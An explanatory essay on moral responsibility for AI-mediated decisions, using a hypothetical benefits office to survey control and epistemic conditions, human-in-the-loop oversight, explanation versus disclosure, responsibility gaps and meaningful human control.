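# Human Oversight, Transparency and Moral Responsibility for AI-Mediated Decisions

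## What makes someone morally responsible for an AI-mediated decision?

Someone is morally responsible for an action or outcome when their relation to it makes it appropriate to praise or blame them for it. An AI-mediated decision is a decision or message that an AI system has made, recommended, drafted or carried out for a person or institution, such as a score that settles a loan application or an email that an AI assistant wrote and sent. Philosophers mostly built their theories of responsibility around one human being whose action has a direct and visible result. AI-mediated decisions fit these theories poorly because several people have each done part of the work, often years apart, and software has done a part that used to require judgement.

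In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claim, scores it for eligibility, and drafts a refusal letter when the score falls below a set threshold. The letter waits in a queue until a caseworker clicks "approve", and then the system sends it. The caseworker approves a refusal for a claimant who is entitled to the money. The claimant lost a part-time job in March, but the system used an earnings record that still showed her wages, which put her over the income limit.

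The developer built the scoring model and chose which records it uses. The office bought and deployed it. A manager set the cutoff score and the number of files each caseworker must clear in a day, and the caseworker entered the decision with a click. The claimant belongs in this account too, because responsibility is owed to somebody. *Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who described responsibility as a three-part relation in which a person is responsible to others for something.

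The developer, office, manager and caseworker all helped cause the refusal, but this does not settle who is morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, and who may well be blameless because they had no reason to expect it.

Liability determines who must pay or face a legal sanction, and a law can assign it to a party that did nothing wrong. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, an early writer on computer ethics, proposed making software developers strictly liable, like manufacturers of hazardous materials, as Trystan Goetze recounts in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*. Under such a rule, the developer could owe the claimant compensation even if every engineer had taken proper care. The manager, who set a pace at which nobody could read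 the files, might owe nothing in law and still deserve most of the blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Nissenbaum also thought that relying on liability alone could let the other parties consider themselves free of responsibility once one party has paid.

### The control condition and the epistemic condition

The usual test for moral responsibility goes back to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle separates actions that earn praise or blame from those that earn pardon or pity, and he places what people do under compulsion or owing to ignorance in the second group. An action is compelled when its "moving principle" lies outside the agent, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. A voluntary action starts in the agent, who is aware of the particular circumstances.

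Philosophers now state this as two requirements. The control condition is that the agent had enough influence over what happened. The epistemic condition is that the agent knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it risked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents the pair as the standard view, though *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition.

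The caseworker had control in the plainest sense, since no letter leaves the office without his click and nobody physically forced him to click. But suppose he faces discipline if he falls behind on his quota. Aristotle considered a similar case, in which sailors throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save the ship. Aristotle called such actions mixed and counted them as closer to voluntary, because the agent chooses them at the time. He reserved pardon for pressure that "overstrains human nature". A daily quota hardly does that, so the hurried caseworker acts voluntarily. How harshly to judge him depends on what he stood to lose and what he knew he was giving up to avoid losing it.

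Control also comes in degrees. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe how automation in public administration moved discretion from the "street-level" officials who meet citizens to the "system-level" managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. If the caseworker can approve or return the file on his screen but cannot correct an earnings figure, he controls whether the letter goes out but not its content. The developer and the manager control the content without having heard of this claimant.

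A reviewer may be morally responsible for a decision even if he could not have changed it. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, support this view. In a version set in the benefits office, the software has a rule, unknown to the caseworker, that would overturn any objection and send the refusal letter anyway. The caseworker raises no objection and approves the refusal because he despises people who claim benefits. He could not have stopped it, but it still seems right to blame him, since he acted for his own reasons and the hidden rule never came into play. Critics dispute whether such cases rule out every alternative, but the intuition that he is to blame is hard to give up.

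The standard example for the epistemic condition is uncomfortably close to a click on "approve". John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Philosophers discuss four things of which John might have to be aware before anyone can blame him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out:

- what he is doing, under a description that matters ("starting the treadmill with Mary on it", where "pressing a button" is too thin);
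- its moral significance, either that it is wrong or that it has the features that make it wrong;
- its likely consequences;
- the alternatives open to him.

The caseworker knows that he is approving a letter, but not that he is refusing money to a person entitled to it, which is the description of his act that matters. He knows in a general way that wrong refusals hurt people. Some philosophers would count this as enough awareness of the consequences, while others would ask whether he foresaw this particular kind of harm. He may also have stopped thinking of the "return" button as a real alternative.

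Only some kinds of ignorance excuse the caseworker. Aristotle allowed pardon for ignorance of particulars, such as mistaking a sharpened spear for one with a button on its point, but not for ignorance of what one ought to do. By this standard, the caseworker can be excused for not knowing that the claimant's job had ended, but not for not knowing that he should read the file first. Even the first excuse fails if he was careless, because Aristotle thought people have it in their power to take care. If a letter from the claimant's former employer was in the file and the caseworker never opened it, his ignorance is his own fault. If the office gave him only a score and a draft, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

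Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others take this reasoning to a conclusion that most people find hard to accept. Suppose that ignorance is culpable only if an earlier act caused it, such as skipping the training on the system, and that the agent is to blame for that act only if he was fully aware at the time that it was wrong and would leave him ignorant. If he was not aware, we must look for a still earlier act, and so on. The caseworker may never have had such a moment of awareness, because he drifted into not looking. On this argument he is blameless, and so are many other people whom we ordinarily blame.

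Opponents reply that requiring awareness sets the standard too high. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed her mind. And if only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking. Aristotle would have held people responsible for drifting into carelessness in the first place. He argued that people who live slackly make themselves careless and are responsible for having done so, just as a man is responsible for throwing a stone even though he can no longer call it back. This argument is persuasive for habits people form on their own, but less so for a habit that a manager's quota helped to form.

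### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the caseworker meets both conditions. It is still unclear what the claimant or anyone else may do about it. Philosophers distinguish several senses of "responsible" here, two of which Watson described in 1996. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses their own character or commitments. A person is accountable when others can properly blame them, sanction them or ask them to make amends. Because accountability exposes people to harsh treatment, it raises questions of fairness. Watson allowed that blame might need tempering for someone whose circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standard they violated.

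T. M. Scanlon and the philosophers who follow him take a stricter view. They hold that conduct reflecting the agent's own judgements about what counts as a reason is enough for blame, whatever shaped those judgements. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) objected that this conflates distinct senses of responsibility. He argued that answerability is a separate sense, which applies when others can properly ask a person for their reasons. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others.

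In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrowed Shoemaker's title, Angela Smith (2012) denied that responsibility has three senses. She argued that to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it, and that accountability is just answerability when someone has violated an obligation to others. She noted that someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for an explanation, not a justification, because height does not depend on a person's judgement of reasons. But she thought people are responsible for failures to notice things and for many unintended omissions, since these usually reflect what a person considers important.

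The dispute is unresolved, but it is useful to keep the three terms apart whoever is right. It is doubtful that the refusal expresses the caseworker's character if he would have read the file given ten more minutes. He is clearly answerable for the click, and "the score was low" is a weak answer, but he cannot justify the score itself. Someone might tell the claimant that the model gave heavy weight to the earnings field. On Smith's distinction, this gives her a cause of the refusal, much as genes explain height, when she asked for a reason that somebody had weighed and thought good enough. Whether the office should discipline the caseworker is a question of accountability, and there the quota and the missing field on his screen count in his favour.

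The responsibility discussed so far is for a refusal that has already been issued. Responsibility can also look forward, to what people must do to prevent harm or repair it. Don Gotterbarn, who helped write a code of ethics for computing professionals, illustrated the difference with a programmer who wrote software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer solved the problem as set but never considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gotterbarn held that a profession that thinks only about blame afterwards teaches its members to look for excuses, when their duty is to consider whom their work might harm.

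Goetze applies the forward-looking idea to what happens after the harm. When a small child breaks something, we do not blame the parents as if they had broken it themselves, but we do expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. On the Blog of the APA, Goetze argues that developers and the institutions that deploy their systems stand in a similar relation to what those systems do. At the benefits office, someone would have to reopen the claim, apologise and correct the earnings feed, even if nobody meets the conditions for blame. (Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for theories, such as Moritz Schlick's, that justify blame by its good effects on future behaviour. That is a separate idea.)

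### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight means monitoring, checking or constraining an AI system in use, with the power to change what it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate and carried out by people the organisation has assigned and trained for the role, and that it is effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe. By that measure, a caseworker who clicks through many letters but never stops a wrong one is not overseeing the system effectively.

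*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three forms that the field usually distinguishes, each with its own weakness.

| Form | At the benefits office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: a human approves each output | No letter goes out until the caseworker clicks | Slow, and approval becomes rubber-stamping under volume |
| On the loop: a human monitors and steps in when needed | Letters go out at noon unless the caseworker stops them | Relies on vigilance, which fades |
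| Over the loop: a human sets goals and limits in advance and reviews results | The manager sets the score line and reads a monthly report | Individual harm comes to light late |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two more cleanly by what happens if the human does nothing. If the letter stays in the queue while the caseworker is at lunch, he is a gate, and he is in the loop. If the letter goes out without him, he is a switch on the loop, able to divert the process but not needed for it to run. A required sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as another, "anticipatory" kind of on-the-loop control, which governs future decisions as a class. The manager's monthly report may protect later claimants, but it comes too late to stop this letter.

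They also read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring corrective oversight, which means that someone must be placed and equipped to catch and change what the process produces. This is a different job from being a required step in the process. One person can hold both jobs, as the caseworker does, but his click alone proves only that he completed the required step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar blurring between user and overseer when AI agents ask the people they work for to approve their actions.

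A person's place in the process also doesn't show how they reached their judgement. One caseworker may read the file and form a view before looking at the score, while another opens a finished refusal letter and looks for a reason to disagree. Both review the decision before it is issued, but Baum and Laux note that a human's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Theories of meaningful human control try to specify those means.

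### Explaining a decision and disclosing the AI

Transparency can also mean either explanation or disclosure, which are easy to confuse. An explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision, while disclosure tells people that AI was involved and in what role. The refusal letter could include either without the other. "An automated system helped to prepare this decision" discloses the AI but doesn't help the claimant find the mistake. "Our records show wages from your employer in April" doesn't mention AI, but it is the sentence she needs, because she can reply with proof that the job ended in March.

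The explanation is plainly worth more to this claimant, but she learns only from disclosure that perhaps nobody read her file, and that other people may have received the same wrong letter for the same reason.

Goetze's example of a loan application shows how explanation connects to responsibility. An applicant who deals with a human adviser can ask for the adviser's reasons, dispute them, and appeal to a supervisor or regulator. An applicant who deals only with a computer may get no reasons and may not know whom to appeal to. Goetze argues on the Blog of the APA that better accuracy would not solve this problem, because even the most accurate system makes some errors and someone has to answer for them.

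### Could the AI system be responsible?

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which Goetze reproduces, reads "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Most philosophers still accept the premise for existing systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their various reasons. Deborah Johnson argues that computers have no mental states and no purposes of their own, only functions that reflect the intentions of designers and users. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro point out that computers cannot suffer, so punishing them makes no sense. Bernd Stahl argues that they cannot reason morally because they do not understand the meaning of what they process. Watson's account of blame supports the same conclusion, since it treats blame as a moral demand, which has a point only if its target can understand it.

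The dissenters are fewer, and their claims are modest. Daniel Dennett held in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, but said that the computers of the time did not. John Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it acts without direct control, appears to act intentionally, and fills a role with duties that it seems to understand. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went furthest in 2004, arguing that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible, much as we correct a dog that has done damage without thinking it morally responsible. On their view, people can modify or delete a system that behaves badly without insisting on finding a human culprit.

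The encyclopedia's survey dates from February 2023, and systems that talk fluently about their own reasons have since become common. This makes the reply to Dennett, who required the ability to reflect on one's own mental states, somewhat harder to defend. It does much less to weaken the position of Stahl, who would say that talking fluently about reasons is not the same as understanding them, or of Sparrow and Asaro, whose objection does not depend on fluency.

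Floridi and Sanders's proposal also has a practical drawback. If no person meets the conditions for blame and the system cannot meet them, the refusal falls into a responsibility gap. Treating the software as the accountable party can seem to fill that gap, but Johnson objects that it draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the system. If the office deleted the scoring model, the claimant would still have neither her money nor an explanation for the refusal.

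## Can AI cause harm for which no one is responsible?

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The letter refusing a claimant because of out-of-date wage figures is probably not an example, because the developer and the manager can share the blame, even if dividing it between them would take an inquiry.

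A better candidate for such harm involves a system that learns. Suppose the benefits office installs a model that keeps adjusting to the claims it processes. In the first months, several people who had recently changed banks turn out to have undeclared earnings, and the model starts to treat a change of bank as a warning sign. Nobody wrote this rule or knows about it. The model then gives a low score to a woman who changed banks because she had left her husband and their joint account. The developer had tested the model carefully, and the office had followed the instructions. The caseworker reads her file, finds nothing that contradicts the score, and approves the refusal.

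### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the usual division of responsibility for machines. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and a user who switches it on accepts responsibility for that specified behavior. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

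Machines that learn upset this division, because they no longer behave only as their makers specified. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Engineers could find faults in older software by reading the program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, and people can discover what it has learned only by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must also make some errors to learn, so better programming would not remove them all.

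In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control choices it bases on its later experience. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Putting the aircraft on trial would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be responsible for what they do.

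Put together, the two papers make an argument of this form:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen what it might do.
2. Nobody has that control and foresight over some of the things that learning or autonomous machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible either.
4. Some of the resulting harms nevertheless call for someone to be responsible.
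5. So some harms fall into a responsibility gap.
6. Such a gap is a serious moral problem, which society must either close or avoid creating.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, so morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons. In his view, respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for killing them, and it would be unfair to meet this requirement by punishing an officer for choices the officer did not control.

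Sparrow's argument supports step 4 better than Matthias's does. Matthias describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through nobody's fault, and he accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He therefore needs to explain why the stranded executive's case is different. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) offers a way to distinguish the two cases. A gap exists only where strong intuitions demand more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone, so a house destroyed by a storm does not count. Da Silva also reports Johannes Himmelreich's condition that a person who had done the same thing would be responsible. A caseworker who routinely refused people for changing banks would be responsible for those refusals.

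The claim in step 2 that nobody has enough control is harder to assess. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are still like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The benefits model seems closer to artillery than to a robot soldier with goals of its own. The office knows the model will wrongly refuse some people, though not which ones. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a known error rate does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. That seems right, but the office can still be responsible for running a system with that error rate and giving people no quick way to correct its mistakes.

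### Four gaps and four letters

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that this argument covers only culpability, meaning blameworthiness for wrongdoing. They think AI also threatens three other kinds of responsibility.

The refusal of the woman who changed banks is a possible culpability gap, because everyone involved seems to have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that such a gap can arise even when a system doesn't learn. Long before AI, large organisations produced similar cases in which many people each contributed a little to a harm (the problem of many hands). If such excuses become common, people have less reason to take care, and victims may go without compensation and may also look for a scapegoat.

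Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "moral accountability" for the duty to explain one's reasons to others, which is close to answerability. In this version of the case, the woman phones the caseworker, who is sympathetic and willing to talk. He tells her that her score was low, but when she asks why, he doesn't know. The developer could not tell her either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain to a patient how an AI system arrived at a diagnosis.

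Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their actions to a public body or forum that can question them. Suppose refusals double in a year and a local councillor asks why. The office refers her to the model's supplier, which says the details are a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some US states.

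Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. People may fail in this duty because they do not see that they have it, or because they lack the ability or motivation to act on it. At the benefits office, this active responsibility gap opens before any letter goes out. The developer's engineers regard wrongful refusals as the office's concern, while the office assumes that the engineers have dealt with them, so nobody asks what a wrong refusal would do to a person with no savings. Or one engineer might ask, but lack both the training to look for bad rules and the nerve to delay the launch.

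A remedy for one of these gaps may do little for the others. A model that people could read would help the caseworker explain the refusal, but if people could make sense of the rule only afterwards, they might still have an excuse for not preventing the refusal. A law that compensated every victim regardless of fault would pay the woman without giving her a reason for the refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a new technique or a new law to solve the whole problem.

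Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one name, because they have different causes and need different remedies. He would reserve the term for the mismatch between the responsibility people demand and the responsibility anyone bears. His usage is tidier, but the longer list is more useful to the office. The office could give claimants its reasons, open the model to public scrutiny and assign someone to look for bad rules, all without settling whether anyone is to blame for a refusal that nobody could have foreseen.

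### Is there really nobody to hold responsible?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard rejects the conclusion in step 5. According to Da Silva, Tigard thinks that the debate has concentrated too much on accountability, and that other responsibility practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some of the apparent gaps. This casts doubt on step 1, because a person may owe others an answer without having had the control that blame requires. The head of the benefits office can explain why the office bought the model, how staff tested it and how to appeal. These are real answers, but they don't answer the woman's question of why the office refused her. Da Silva adds that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there may be several kinds of gap, and closing one need not close another.

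In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke disputes Sparrow's version of step 2, the claim that nobody has enough control. He argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This may work for an army, where each rank has defined duties towards the rank below, but the benefits office has no comparable chain of command over the company that built its model.

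In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give a more thorough denial. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They think that philosophers who believe they have found such a case have usually overlooked one of two possibilities. It may have been an accident, in which case blame was never fitting and step 4 fails. Or someone may be indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but could have stayed sober. In that case step 2 fails, because someone did have control earlier.

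On this view, whether anyone is to blame for the woman's refusal depends on what people could have done beforehand. If the developer knew that such models pick up false warning signs, and neither the developer nor the office arranged for anyone to look for them, both are indirectly to blame. If everyone took proper care, she has suffered a misfortune. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller take a similar view of accidents. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame.

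Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but that the standard for AI is still disputed. They also object to leaving the standard to technical experts, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect when the public would disagree. Without an agreed standard, it is very hard to tell an accident from negligence. Nobody can say whether the woman was wronged or just unlucky until it is settled whether the office should have checked a random sample of refusals every week or whether once a year was enough.

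Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real fault is what they call a control gap. An artificial agent can have causal control over an outcome without moral control, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when the agent has less moral control than it ought to have or at least imitate. The benefits model affects whether people can pay their rent, but it cannot take into account that a woman has just left her husband. They argue that people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and suggest four methods: making the artificial agent a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, safety engineering, and social control.

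An advantage of this proposal is that the duty applies before anyone suffers harm, so nobody has to find a culprit first. Questions of responsibility remain, however. If people have a duty to close control gaps, those who neglect it are open to blame when harm follows, and someone has to decide whose duty it was. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), divides the old concept into "control misalignments" and "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is difficult to identify who is to blame. The letter based on out-of-date wages fits the epistemic description well, because several people were at fault but the claimant cannot find out who they were.

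### Can people volunteer for responsibility?

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even with no other causal link to its actions. This is an exception to step 1, since the volunteer would be responsible without having had control.

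The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objected that people cannot make themselves blameworthy just by accepting blame. To blame someone is to find fault with them, and a commander who did nothing wrong is not at fault just because she says she accepts blame. If she did do something wrong, she deserves blame whether or not she accepts it. Kiener thought that people could, however, make themselves answerable by an act of will, much as they can give permission by saying so, and that they could do this before or after the harm.

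The head of the benefits office could write to claimants, "I answer for every decision this system makes." The woman would then have a named person who owed her a reply, which would be a considerable improvement. But a less conscientious head could choose to stay silent, and she would have no such person.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener gives people less choice about whether they are responsible. He now argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, anyone who causes a kind of harm that they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. After a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle, the people to consider would include the software engineers, the quality assurance team, the compliance officers, the interface designers and the user. The difficulty is then how to deal with so many responsible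 people in practice.

Kiener makes clear that he means answerability, not blameworthiness. His account is therefore compatible with much of what Matthias and Sparrow say, since a dozen people could owe the woman an answer even if she could fairly blame none of them. Their answers might not help her much. The engineer can explain the training method and the manager can explain the purchase, but neither can say why a change of bank counted against her.

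### Would a gap be so bad?

Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but denies step 6, that they are a serious problem. Marc Champagne quotes his argument at length in order to attack it. Königs holds that a gap can plausibly arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. If a manufacturer or operator was negligent or reckless, they are to blame in the ordinary way, however autonomous the system was. This also answers the common worry that people will stop taking care once nobody can blame them. They still have reason to take care, because they escape blame only if they do.

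In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne argues that it is contradictory to say a responsibility gap is not a problem. He compares the term to "calamity". A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but calling it a calamity implies that something bad has happened. "Responsibility gap" has a similar implication, he argues, because holding people responsible is good, so being unable to do so must be bad. Champagne also denies that carelessness can explain what a truly autonomous machine does. He says its builders have no say in its choices, and even a morally faultless company could not foresee them.

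Champagne's point about meaning establishes very little. Königs could agree that every gap is regrettable in one respect and still say that we need not worry much about it. Champagne claims only that a gap is at least a problem in the way the mind-body problem is. His point about autonomy is more substantial, but it applies to few machines, if any. He says that only autonomy in a strict sense resembling free will creates a gap, and that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. If so, Matthias's lift does not create a gap, although Champagne relies on it as a real example. If unpredictability is enough to create a gap, as the lift example suggests, then builders can foresee that something will go wrong and prepare for it, which is all Königs asks of them. The benefits model is unpredictable in the same way as the lift. Königs therefore has the better argument about the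 office, provided that there is some agreed standard of care by which to judge it.

John Danaher goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His paper *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), which Rebecca Crootof reviewed for Jotwell, considers choices in which moral reasons conflict and no answer is comfortable, such as which patient gets the last ventilator. People can pretend that the choice is easy, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with it. Danaher thinks each response has drawbacks. Those who make the choice may suffer for it or become scapegoats, and handing it to another person only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but it may leave nobody responsible for the result.

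Crootof's summary includes the example of content moderators, who look at disturbing material all day so that other people don't have to. Software that did the job equally well would spare them a great deal of harm. Danaher does not recommend handing every hard choice to machines, and he discusses the worry that organisations would use them to evade responsibility.

Both women at the benefits office were entitled to the money, and paying them would have wronged nobody, so neither refusal was a tragic choice. Danaher's argument would apply better to a hardship fund with 200 deserving applications and money for only 50 families. A caseworker who had to choose might lie awake over it, and would be relieved to leave the choice to a model, or even a lottery. But it is less clear that the families who got nothing would be better off, since some of them might prefer that a person had found it hard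 to turn them down.

### People do not fully understand themselves either

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap* (2024) that the control and epistemic conditions for responsibility are a red herring in discussions of AI, because evidence from the cognitive sciences shows that individual human beings have similar trouble meeting them. This challenges the common assumption that AI is unusual because nobody fully understands or controls what it does. People are often wrong about why they acted, and they control their behaviour less well than they suppose. A caseworker who refuses a claim without using AI may do so because he dislikes the claimant's handwriting, yet sincerely say that he was applying the income rules. If this sort of ignorance cancelled responsibility, people would be responsible for very little of what they do.

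Vallor and Vierkant therefore turn to philosophers who have revised the idea of responsibility in response to such findings. These instrumentalists argue that holding people responsible is justified largely because it makes them better agents, teaching them to notice reasons they had missed and to act on those reasons in future. The caseworker can therefore be held responsible for refusing the claim even if he did not understand his own motives at the time, as long as he can learn from the claimant's complaint. Vallor and Vierkant think this forward-looking approach could also help people to govern AI.

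The gap they do find is one of vulnerability. The claimant is vulnerable to the caseworker, who can deprive her of her rent money, but he is also vulnerable to her. Her anger can shame him, and he may lose sleep over what he did to her or want her forgiveness. An AI system can harm her just as badly, but nothing she says or feels can matter to it, so there is no agent on the other side whom she can affect in return.

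The argument shows that opacity alone does not excuse people, but a caseworker may still not have to answer for a model's hidden workings as he would for his own hidden motives, because the workings are not his. On the instrumentalist view, the purpose of blame is better conduct in future, but retraining the model whenever a claimant complains might achieve that more reliably than shame could. A possible answer is that the claimant cannot retrain the model herself. She depends on a developer or an office to take her complaint seriously, so there must still be people who can be moved by it.

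This affects what a human reviewer can contribute. People often add a reviewer so that someone will understand and control the decision. Matthias thought that this was often impossible, because the machine may have more information than the person supervising it or may work too fast. He also noted that nobody would need the machine if a human expert were available to check every result. Sparrow adds the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that an AI system has labelled as an enemy. The pilot makes the final decision, but it depends on the AI system's judgement. The caseworker who sees a score on his screen is in much the same position. If Vallor and Vierkant are right about people, his own judgement is also partly opaque, so adding him puts a second opaque process after the first.

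The reviewer can add someone whom the claimant is able to affect, but in the benefits office as described, he hardly does even this. He fears his manager, who can discipline him for working too slowly, but he never hears from the people he refuses. It would help if he signed the letters with his own name, took calls from the recipients, and had the authority to reopen a claim and report a suspected bad rule to the developer. A reviewer with none of these powers could approve every letter without narrowing the vulnerability gap.

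### An older disagreement

After twenty years, philosophers still disagree about whether there are responsibility gaps. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think this is because the two sides have different ideas of what responsibility is and seldom say so. This difference goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Before Strawson, philosophers usually assumed that certain capacities make a person responsible, and that this makes it right to hold them responsible. Strawson reversed the order, arguing that responsibility consists in our practices of holding one another responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.

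Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors into two camps by the language each used to write about responsibility. They put those who based responsibility on capacities such as autonomy or control in the "being responsible" camp, and those who based it on evolving social practices in the "holding responsible" camp. Only some in the first camp, including Sparrow, believe in responsibility gaps, and Oimann and Tollon found no one in the second camp who does. This makes sense, since someone who thinks practices determine who is responsible will not expect to find a separate fact that the practices fail to match.

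The practice-based view has an obvious difficulty. If most people began to blame small children for their actions, that would not make the children responsible. Defenders of the view usually reply that blame must also be fitting, but then they have to explain what makes it fitting without appealing to control and knowledge. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether responsibility gaps exist.

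Their diagnosis helps to explain why Sparrow's argument about control would not persuade someone who starts from the ways in which people demand answers from one another. It is less useful for understanding Königs and Danaher, who allow that gaps can exist and ask how much they matter, which is a question about value. But it does show what is at stake if claimants and appeal tribunals come to hold the head of the benefits office responsible for every refusal, including the one that followed from the change of bank. A philosopher who puts being responsible first would say that they might all be mistaken, and would ask what the head of the office could have foreseen. A philosopher who puts holding responsible first would ask only whether their response was fitting, and would conclude that there was no gap if it was.

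## What kind of human control makes someone responsible?

The caseworker at the benefits office controls the refusal letters in the sense that none goes out until he clicks. This hardly seems enough to make him responsible for a rule about changed bank accounts that nobody has shown him. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the kind of control that would be enough. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments in that debate agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but nobody had worked out in detail what would make that control meaningful.

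*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with the ways in which control can fall short. An operator whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence much. Another operator may have real influence but know too little about what the machine can do to use it well. Holding either operator responsible would be unfair, and a criminal court might find it hard to do.

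### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Their theory adapts one that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in 1998 for ordinary human action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has causes. On their account, a person is responsible for an action when they have guidance control over it, which depends on the process, or "mechanism", that led to the action.

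The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that, in a wide enough range of situations, it must enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to. Her mechanism fails this requirement because she cannot act on even a strong reason.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. It is their own if they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random, and cannot shift responsibility for the outcome to the coin.

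Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to mechanisms that include machines and several people, so the two requirements apply to the whole mechanism. At the benefits office, the mechanism would consist of the earnings records, the scoring model, the cutoff and the caseworker.

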